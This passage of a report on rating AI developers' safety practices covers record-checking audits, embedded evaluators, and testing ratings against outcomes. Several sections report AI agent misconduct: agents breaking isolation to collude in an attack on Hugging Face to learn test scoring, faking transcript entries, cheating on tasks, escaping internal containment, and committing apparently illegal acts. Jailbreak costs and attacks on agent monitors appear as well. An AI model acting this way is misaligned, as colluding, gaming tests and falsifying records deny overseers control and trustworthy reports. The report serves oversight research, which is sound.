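A government agency could apply more pressure, and SB 53 would protect some of what staff told a federal authority or the Attorney General. But staff might reasonably mistake the agency's interviews for an investigation. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI, and an engineer who brings a lawyer is unlikely to talk freely about a recent launch meeting. An American agency would also have little power over DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

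Among non-profits, METR has the technical knowledge and some of the access needed, but it relies on the companies' goodwill for its other work. AIWI already surveys the companies' staff, but it has a policy of not comparing companies, which it would have to change. The Future of Life Institute has experience grading companies, though some staff may distrust an organisation that campaigns on AI.

A university survey team is probably the best choice to run the interviews, provided it has an ethics board, funding that doesn't come from AI developers, and technical advisers who help write the questions and score the transcripts. It would have to start with whichever companies agreed and list the others as having refused. A pilot at two companies would cost perhaps $450,000, because most of the design work is needed even for a pilot this small. It would give the first real figure for how well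 two interviews at an AI developer agree.

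## Checking what staff say against records and direct inspection

When a company has coached its staff, or they all admire the chief executive, interviewing more of them only repeats the same error. A rater can find the error by comparing their answers with records made for other purposes, such as access logs, dated test results and messages colleagues sent each other at the time.

Developers sometimes base important conclusions on staff opinion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to a review by METR. The employees may well have been right, but a log of the tasks that researchers gave the model, and of how many it finished, would have been a better check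 than surveying more staff.

### Tracing a release through the records

The procedure below is a suggestion that borrows from financial auditing.

1. Before the interviews, the rater lists every model that the company released or put into internal use in the past year, draws three at random and tells nobody which.
2. The interviewers ask staff about several models, including those three.
3. After the last interview, the rater names the three and asks for four things about each within five working days: the dated test results, the record of the decision to release, any objections that staff raised, and the log of who got access when.
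4. Before opening the files, the rater turns the interview answers into statements that a record could contradict, such as "the safety team recorded a pass before most engineers got the model".
5. Two people independently mark each statement as confirmed, contradicted or unsettled.

The list of systems has to include research models and versions built for a single customer. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

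The company should hand over original documents rather than a summary. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents that already existed, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are the most useful for checking an interview, because employees didn't write them to answer a reviewer's questions.

It also helps to work backwards, by picking an objection from the files and seeing whether anyone mentioned it in an interview. Starting from the interviews reveals things staff described that didn't happen, while this reveals events that nobody described, such as a tester's complaint that a manager ignored.

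Suppose a company skipped its safety tests for two of last year's ten models. A random check of one model has a 20% chance of including at least one of those two. The chance rises to 53% for three models and 78% for five. Checking three models makes it risky for a company to skip tests, but it can't show that the company never does.

Records show whether staff used a safeguard, but not always whether it works, so the rater may have to watch it being tested. For example, an engineer could try to open a model that is still under review while the rater watches, or the rater could attend an emergency drill. In a more demanding inspection at Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Interviews would have been unlikely to reveal these, because the staff didn't know about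 them.

### One answer and three possible sets of files

In the earlier example of checks before internal use, a fictional engineer's answer scored a 4. He said that his coding tool blocked a new model until the safety review ended on Thursday, and that one colleague got it early with the safety team's approval. Suppose the rater draws this model and the company has 2,000 engineers.

| Result | What the files contain | Score |
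|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The safety team recorded a pass at 2:40 on Thursday, and the software opened access to the same version at 3:10. The colleague's exception is the only one. A later note lists two tests that the team added because of what it saw in the first week. | Rises to 5 |
| Contradicted | 140 engineers had been using the model since the previous Friday through a different tool, and nobody recorded their exceptions. The safety team had tested an earlier version. | Falls to 3 |
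| Unsettled | The test results are complete, but the company deletes all access logs after 30 days. | Stays at 4, marked as unconfirmed |

The confirmed answer gains a point because the files show that the company learned from the first week of use, which the engineer didn't know. He may also have been honest in the contradicted case, since he could see only his own tool. The company still gets a 3 in that case because most of its engineers waited for the tests.

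If a missing file leaves an answer unsettled, the score should depend on why the file is missing. The score shouldn't drop if the company deleted the file under a policy that applies to everything and that it adopted long before the rating. But if the software is supposed to block access until somebody records a pass, and the company can't find that record, the block probably doesn't work as the engineer described, and a 3 is more appropriate. If the company has the file but refuses without good reason to show it, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

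A match should raise the rater's confidence by less than a contradiction lowers it. Suppose the rater thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being accurate. A randomly chosen file would match the answer 95% of the time if it is accurate, and 30% of the time if it isn't. A match then raises the probability to

(0.6 × 0.95)/(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 83%

while a mismatch lowers it to about 10%. If the company chooses which file to show, the file might match 98% of accurate answers and 80% of inaccurate ones. A match would then raise the probability only to 65%, so a folder of documents that the company picked is worth very little.

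A company's records can also help correct interview answers that nobody checked. If its interviews scored 0.5 points higher than its records, on average, across ten checked items, the rater can subtract 0.5 points from its other interview scores. This is a rough estimate of the bias the interviews share, which extra interviews can't remove. If the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8/√10, or 0.25 points. The correction also assumes that staff exaggerated about as much on the unchecked items.

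Tracing three models might take 20 working days per company. At the earlier rate of $1,000 a day, that would add $200,000 to the cost of a ten-company round, which is about $1.1 million.

### When polluters chose their own auditors

The best evidence on how to choose and pay inspectors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Certain polluting plants there have to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

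The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system:

- plants got a randomly assigned auditor;
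- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their characters. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

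The economists made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Its lessons are also harder to apply to safety committees than to chimneys, because a particulate reading can be compared with a legal limit, while two honest people can disagree about whether a committee has real authority. A rater of AI developers could still copy most of the design by assigning assessors at random, paying them from a common fund, and having a second team repeat one in five of the record checks. If the second team disagreed with the first far more often than two scorers of the same transcript usually do, somebody would need to find out why.

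### When nursing homes had to submit payroll records

A US government website gives nursing homes up to five stars, based partly on how many staff they have. For years, the homes reported their own staffing for the two weeks before their annual inspection. In 2016 they had to start submitting daily figures based on payroll records, and in April 2018 the government began using those figures to set the star ratings.

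Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News reported in *It's Almost Like a Ghost Town* (2018) that seven in ten nursing homes had lower staffing under the new payroll-based method, and that the average decrease was 12%. Some of the difference may come from the rules for counting hours, such as whether to include meal breaks. But the payroll data also showed patterns that a two-week form could not. In *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019), Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski found that staffing fell at weekends and rose around inspections. Over a year, 54% of homes met the government's expected staffing level for their residents less than 20% of the time.

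A nursing home's payroll records are harder to inflate than a form it fills out about its staffing, because employees complain if they are underpaid and the home loses money if it overstates their hours. But the records don't show whether the staff on duty gave good care.

AI developers have similar records. The software that controls access to models logs who opened which version and when. The system that allocates computing power records how much each team received. These records would help raters score whether safety teams get the resources they need, which interviews and headcounts measure poorly. Engineers rely on both systems for their daily work, so falsifying the records for a rater would disrupt that work.

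### How deep an audit has to go

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance describe how much an outsider can reasonably conclude from a given amount of access. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
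| 2: Moderate | Months; decision records, past incidents, samples of test logs, staff in several departments | Sloppy work; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Years; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
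| 4: Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A rating of safety practice measures the gap between policy and practice, so it needs something close to a level 2 audit, in which auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one in use. Record tracing costs less than a full level 2 audit because it leaves out much of the technical work. A rater who only compares dates and decisions would notice a missing test but could easily miss a badly designed one. Both methods assume that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving its examiners. Anyone publishing a score should state these assumptions.

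The levels also have different rules on paying the auditor. At level 2, the company may pay, but the auditor has to disclose the terms and have other sources of income. From level 3 up, somebody other than the company has to pay.

### What records revealed about the Hugging Face break-in

An outsider can learn a lot from records in a few days, as METR did when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used internal transcripts and messages to establish that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, which nobody could have established by examining the damage at Hugging Face.

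The investigators got a fuller picture once OpenAI stopped selecting evidence by its relevance to the attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and worked from about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had interacted with the main message board during the period. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report. The first set was incomplete, though there is no sign that OpenAI chose it to mislead.

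To test the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A rater could test a company's files the same way, by drawing random events from the access log and looking for each one in the decision records. If all 100 events in a random sample turn up, probably fewer than about 3% of such events are missing from the decision records.

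Records can also be false. METR estimated that agents had faked entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the examples it found were small and easy to spot. People can backdate sign-offs too, which is a reason to compare documents with logs that the documents' authors can't edit.

The investigation had serious limits. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. It received so much material that it used AI agents to read most of it, and the investigators didn't notice some of these agents' mistakes for some time. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the agreed scope, so the report covers the behavior of the agents under investigation in much more detail than safety practice, such as who at OpenAI noticed the problem, whom they told and what changed. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to also cover root causes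 and planned countermeasures, which could take weeks or months.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, a few outside evaluators have had continuing access inside AI companies. These embedded assessors are best placed to check what staff say in interviews against records.

Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. One of them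 is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
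- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, but Transluce says the arrangement isn't comparable to that. Safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers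 worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026, should lead to more outside auditing. Six companies, including Google and Meta, have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). But Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with external "auditors or evaluators", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments. Some companies may therefore satisfy the accord with existing arrangements.

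| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad; risk assessments, with access like an employee's | Narrow; mostly how models behave and whether tests and monitoring catch it | No common scope |
| Payment | None, under METR's usual policy, though it accepts free use of models | None for Transluce or, under its usual policy, METR; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | Each company hires its own |
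| Right to publish | Yes; Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but OpenAI can ask for delays, and Transluce can't report on internal-only models | No common rule |
| Company's power to redact | Certain sensitive information; METR can disclose that it happened | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions | No common rule |

One of Apollo's terms would be a particular problem for a rating based on interviews. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be misinformed. But if a tester said that a manager had overruled her and there was no record of it, OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to attest to it, and Apollo could say only that OpenAI had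 declined.

None of the four tasks at OpenAI covers who can delay a launch or what happens to staff who object. METR's access at Anthropic could extend to such questions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can follow decisions, speak directly to employees and verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. A rater wouldn't need to place its own people in every company if assessors already there agreed to trace three models each, using the same procedure.

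### Secrecy and dependence

Readers still have to take much of the first results from Anthropic on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

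Even so, readers learned more than Anthropic's public report had told them. The company had written in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

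Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, thinks verdicts of this kind aren't enough. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the science of these risks is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's private judgment, and that standards can't develop unless the evidence is public.

Companies have real reasons to keep some of this information private. If an evaluator holds the details of a safeguard, attackers could also steal them from the evaluator's computers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave it access to public models, and that in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data. It believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies also worry that an assessor will carry their methods to a competitor, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's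 call for independent reviews* (2026).

These reasons apply less to rating safety practice than to assessing how dangerous a model is. To judge how capable a model is, METR may need exactly the information a rival would want. A rater tracing a release mostly needs dates, version numbers and the names of the people who decided. The company could black out the questions in a weapons test and leave the line showing the test ended on May 14, two days after the launch. Computing budgets are more sensitive, but the rater could read those on the company's premises and publish only a score.

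Investigators' dependence on the company is harder to fix, even when the company doesn't pay them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR acknowledges in the Hugging Face report that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

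METR's reviews of Anthropic have tended to accept the main conclusion and criticise the reasoning. For instance, METR (2026) agreed with the company's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. An independent reviewer would write this if the risk really was low, but a reviewer that hoped to be invited back might write it too. The Gujarat economists could distinguish between these explanations because they had a second set of measurements, which nobody has for METR's reviews.

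Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them by lot would make them less dependent on the companies they assess, but both need more than a handful of qualified evaluators. Both would also conflict with a safeguard that Reuters says companies and evaluators have discussed, which would bar assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That rule would protect trade secrets but prevent a single team from checking every company's records to the same standard. As a compromise, each company could have its own assessors, and a small second team, under strict confidentiality, could have the right to repeat a random sample of their checks at every company.

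## Testing the ratings against outcomes

A rater who has compared interviews with access logs can be fairly sure whether a company tests its models before most staff use them. So far, though, the scoring grid relies on expert opinion about whether companies that do so cause less harm. The WMS economists could check their ratings against company accounts and hospital deaths, but there is no equivalent outcome data for AI developers, so a rater has to choose among several imperfect measures.

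### Five outcomes to choose from

Ideally, the ratings would be tested against events that depend on the rated practices, happen often enough to tell companies apart within a year or two, and are recorded in data the companies don't control.

| Outcome | Independence | Frequency | Practices it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' tests of a model's safeguards | High; outsiders choose the tests and publish the results | Every major release | Checks before release |
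| Incidents | Low; many become public only if the company reports them | A handful a year at the busiest companies | Nearly all, but usage matters too |
| Kept or broken commitments | Medium; outsiders can check only promises that leave public traces | A few a year | Changes to safety rules under deadline pressure |
| Flaws found after release | Fairly high when outsiders find them | Often for small flaws, rarely for serious ones | Checks before release; drawing out a model's full abilities |
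| Time to fix a flaw | Medium; high if an outsider confirms the fix | As often as people find flaws | Response to warning signs; follow-up of incidents |

Tests run by outsiders are the easiest place to start because the data already exist. By early December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the November reports, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

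One model's results can't represent a whole company, though. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same company and the same month, cheated in 18.6%. A rater should average over all the models a company released in the period.

Different tests can also rank companies differently. In July 2026, the security firm F5 (2026) placed an Nvidia model fourth on its leaderboard, behind three from Anthropic and ahead of the flagship models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. In a Gray Swan contest in November, another Nvidia model was the easiest to break of the 24 listed. Nvidia's safeguards would look strong or weak depending on which result the rater used, so the rater has to name the test before seeing any results.

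A test's design determines what counts as safe. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and for now it leaves out topics such as bias, manipulation and privacy. Nvidia and Microsoft helped write the list of risks it is based on, which makes it somewhat less independent as a test of companies that sell models.

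Incidents are closer to what people care about, but the number of incidents depends on how much a company's models do. A developer whose agents carry out a hundred million tasks a month will have more accidents than an equally careful one whose agents do a million. Researchers on workplace injuries have the same problem. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006), a study of 33 companies, points out that earlier work rarely controlled for how hazardous each industry was. A rater would want to know incidents per million tasks, but would have to get the number of tasks from the company.

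Counting broken commitments penalizes companies for making commitments. The four companies that the Future of Life Institute says weakened or dropped pledges to pause are also the top four in its index. DeepSeek and Mistral, which the institute urges to publish a full safety framework, had made far fewer commitments. It would be fairer to choose a list of commitments in advance, record the share each company kept, and list separately those it never made.

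The number of flaws found after release has a similar bias, because more people look for them in popular models. The time a company takes to fix a flaw depends less on popularity, but someone has to decide when to start and stop counting. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. On June 12 the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that involved its hacking abilities. The model returned 19 days later, on July 1. That time included both repairs and the government's decision, so it is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic fixes flaws. A better measure would run from when someone reports the flaw to the company until an outsider finds that the same attack no longer works.

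### Why catastrophes can't be the test

The rating exists to help prevent catastrophes, but there would be far too few of them to test whether low-scoring companies cause more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five careless developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and four careful ones each have a 0.1% chance. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.999⁴⁰, or about 58%, and without any catastrophes even a perfect rating could not be tested this way.

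One catastrophe would not be enough to distinguish a good rating from a random one. It would probably happen at a careless company, but a rating that sorted the nine companies at random into a top four and a bottom five would still put that company in the bottom group five times out of nine. By the time the catastrophe happened, the rating would also have failed at its purpose.

Other dangerous industries therefore study smaller and more frequent events. This works only if the small events share causes with the large ones. A nuclear plant where workers often trip on the stairs isn't necessarily more likely to have a meltdown. For AI developers, an agent using a password nobody gave it is a better event to count than a chatbot giving a wrong date, because the agent's behaviour could plausibly lead to something much worse.

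### When better teams record more errors

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units of two American teaching hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that the units with better-rated leaders had higher recorded error rates.

Medical investigators, working independently of her study, spent six months looking for errors by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. They correlated with how highly staff rated the nurse manager's coaching (0.74) and how well staff thought their unit performed (0.76).

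Edmondson concluded that the recorded error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Several results support this. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with coaching ratings, compared with 0.31 for those that also turned up in the charts. Drug harm that involved no human error was unrelated to the unit's qualities. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

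With only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Edmondson also accepts that her data can't separate actual errors from detected ones, so they don't show that the open units were safer, only that a low count of reported errors is poor evidence of safety.

The same problem affects injury statistics. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear being disciplined or losing bonuses.

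AI incidents may follow this pattern too. *Felony Bench*, a half-joking website, counts apparently illegal acts by AI agents. It attributes eight each to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, one to Meta's and none to Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI have by far the most recorded incidents, but also the best grades in the AI Safety Index. Their models also appear in the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, which covers the July break-ins.

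Anthropic and OpenAI may have more entries because they are more careless, but they may also have more capable agents, let outsiders test them more, or disclose more. Four of Anthropic's eight entries come from a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on agents in its own cybersecurity tests, and two of OpenAI's come from OpenAI's website. A company that refused such tests and published nothing would have no entries. Better grades on the AI Safety Index go with more recorded crime in this tally, but it would be wrong to conclude much from that.

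### What staff surveys predict in nuclear plants and factories

Researchers have spent decades testing whether measures of safety practice predict accidents. Most of these researchers survey staff about safety climate (how employees perceive their workplace's handling of safety) or the closely related idea of safety culture.

The best comparison for AI developers comes from nuclear power, where serious accidents are also extremely rare. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a 2010 survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation. The survey team invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and got 2,876 usable responses. The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 performance measures that the regulator and an industry body collected for the same year and the next.

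The table gives the correlations for eight of these measures. A negative number means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. An asterisk means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as large less than 5% of the time.

| Problem | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings with wider causes | −0.39* | −0.20 |
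| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents that injured workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures, six correlations reached the 5% significance level in the same year and seven in the next. Chance would typically produce about one of these 22 correlations, so there is very probably a real link, though some measures overlap. The link is modest, since a correlation of −0.37 means the survey accounts for about 14% (the correlation squared) of the differences in shutdowns.

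The results vary widely between measures, but a weak correlation would produce inconsistent results even if it were real. If the true correlation were −0.25, a study of 63 sites would fail to reach significance at the 5% level about half the time. Morrow and colleagues stress that one survey and two years of results can't establish that a better safety culture causes better performance. Staff may instead be happier after a good year and therefore rate their site's safety culture more highly.

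Some questions tracked outcomes much better than others. Almost all staff agreed with statements about their own responsibility for safety, such as that it was their job to raise concerns. Their average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and these answers had little relationship with most of the outcomes. Answers about whether colleagues promptly identify and report problems were more informative. Their correlation with allegations to the regulator was −0.41 in the same year and −0.48 in the next.

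That last result complements Edmondson's. Reports inside an organisation can be a good sign, while reports to an outside authority may mean that staff have lost confidence in the internal channels. A rater of AI developers should therefore count internal incident reports and whistleblower complaints separately.

Evidence from chemical manufacturing is weaker. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational company and compared their answers with incidents in the year before and the year after. Agreement that a site did "a good job of routine housekeeping" correlated at −0.42 with the more serious environmental releases over the following year. But the researchers calculated 96 correlations for environmental incidents alone. Seven were significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce about five. Four of the seven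 concerned housekeeping, so the housekeeping result deserves more trust than the others.

None of the 12 survey questions was clearly related to the number of environmental near misses. The average site recorded 7 in the year before the survey, with a standard deviation of 37, so a few sites must have recorded most of them. One would expect this if sites differed mainly in how much they reported. The company's worst incidents, such as those with damage above $150,000, were too rare to analyse even with 62 sites.

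It is also unclear whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or injuries lower the ratings of safety climate. Beus and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt naturally rate their workplace as less safe. An earlier review by Sharon Clarke found the opposite, with a correlation of about 0.22 when the injuries came before the survey and about a third when they came after, although only six studies measured later injuries. To avoid this problem, a rater should score companies first and count only later events.

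### The AI Safety Index and four jailbreak tests

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. It looked for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. The table shows the results from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) beside that month's AI Safety Index.

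| Company | Place in the AI Safety Index | Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Claude Fable 5 | None found; above $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| xAI | 7 | Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The two models whose safeguards held belong to the top two companies in the index. There are six ways to choose two companies out of four, so an index unrelated to safeguards would produce this match one time in six. Counting the order of the other two companies as well lowers the chance to one in 12. Both figures are well short of the usual one-in-20 standard for statistical significance, which no result could have met with only four companies and a tie at the top.

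The comparison is fairer because the index's reviewers used evidence collected by June 3, before Anthropic released Fable 5, so they couldn't have known how it would do. But Fable 5 returned from its government-imposed suspension four weeks before FAR.AI published, so its good result may partly reflect a repair that Anthropic made under outside pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI might also have done well on both measures because they have large safety budgets, regardless of what their staff do day to day.

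The FAR.AI results test only one of the 12 practices listed earlier, checks before release. A developer that had properly attacked its own model, with enough time to act on the results, should have noticed that someone could break it for a few hundred dollars. All the weaknesses FAR.AI found belong to known classes of attack for which defences already exist. The results don't show whether engineers had used the models before testing, who could have delayed the launch, or how well the company protects the weights, so xAI could have excellent security against theft even though it came last here.

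Even for checks before release, FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a lower bound on what attackers can do. The two models withstood the attacks FAR.AI ran, but a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Statistical power with nine companies

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real relationship, and it depends on the strength of the relationship and the number of cases. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and a correlation across nine companies has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The nuclear correlations in the table above are all much weaker than that.

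Measurement error makes matters worse, because noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. This is called attenuation, and the formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between safety practice and an outcome, such as a count of incidents, is 0.6. The rating has a reliability of 0.75, which three interviews per company would give if single interviews correlate with each other at 0.5. The outcome measure has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will then be about 0.6 × √(0.75 × 0.5), or 0.37.

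The number of companies needed for 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Here r is the observed correlation, z is a standard transformation of it, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% level) and 0.84 (for 80% power). With r at 0.37, z is 0.385 and n is about 56, which is more than the number of leading AI developers.

| Reliability of rating | Reliability of outcome | Observed correlation | Companies needed |
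|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 56 |
| 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 34 |
| 0.91 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 20 |

In this example, raising the rating's reliability from 0.75 to 0.91 would take seven more interviews per company and reduce the number of companies needed by ten. Raising the outcome's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce it by 22. A rater with extra money should probably spend it on better outcome data, for instance by paying for the same safeguard tests on every model a company releases. But even with perfect measurement, the test would need 20 companies, and a true correlation of 0.6 is optimistic compared with those found at nuclear plants and factories.

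With nine companies and an expected correlation of 0.37, a test has only about a 16% chance of finding a statistically significant link. A rater who finds none has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the rating works. Even if the observed correlation were exactly 0.37, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.39 to 0.83, so the rating could be excellent, useless or ranking companies backwards.

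A statistically significant result would also be misleading, because the correlation would have to be above 0.67, nearly twice the 0.37 that the rater should expect on average. The first group to announce that its rating predicts incidents will therefore almost certainly overstate how well it does so.

### Comparing teams inside companies

A rater can't increase the number of AI developers, so it needs more observations from the existing ones, which it could get by measuring teams within each company separately. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) found meaningful differences in safety climate between groups in a single organisation, which they attributed to supervisors' discretion in applying formal procedures. They also found that an organisation's overall climate affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of their own group.

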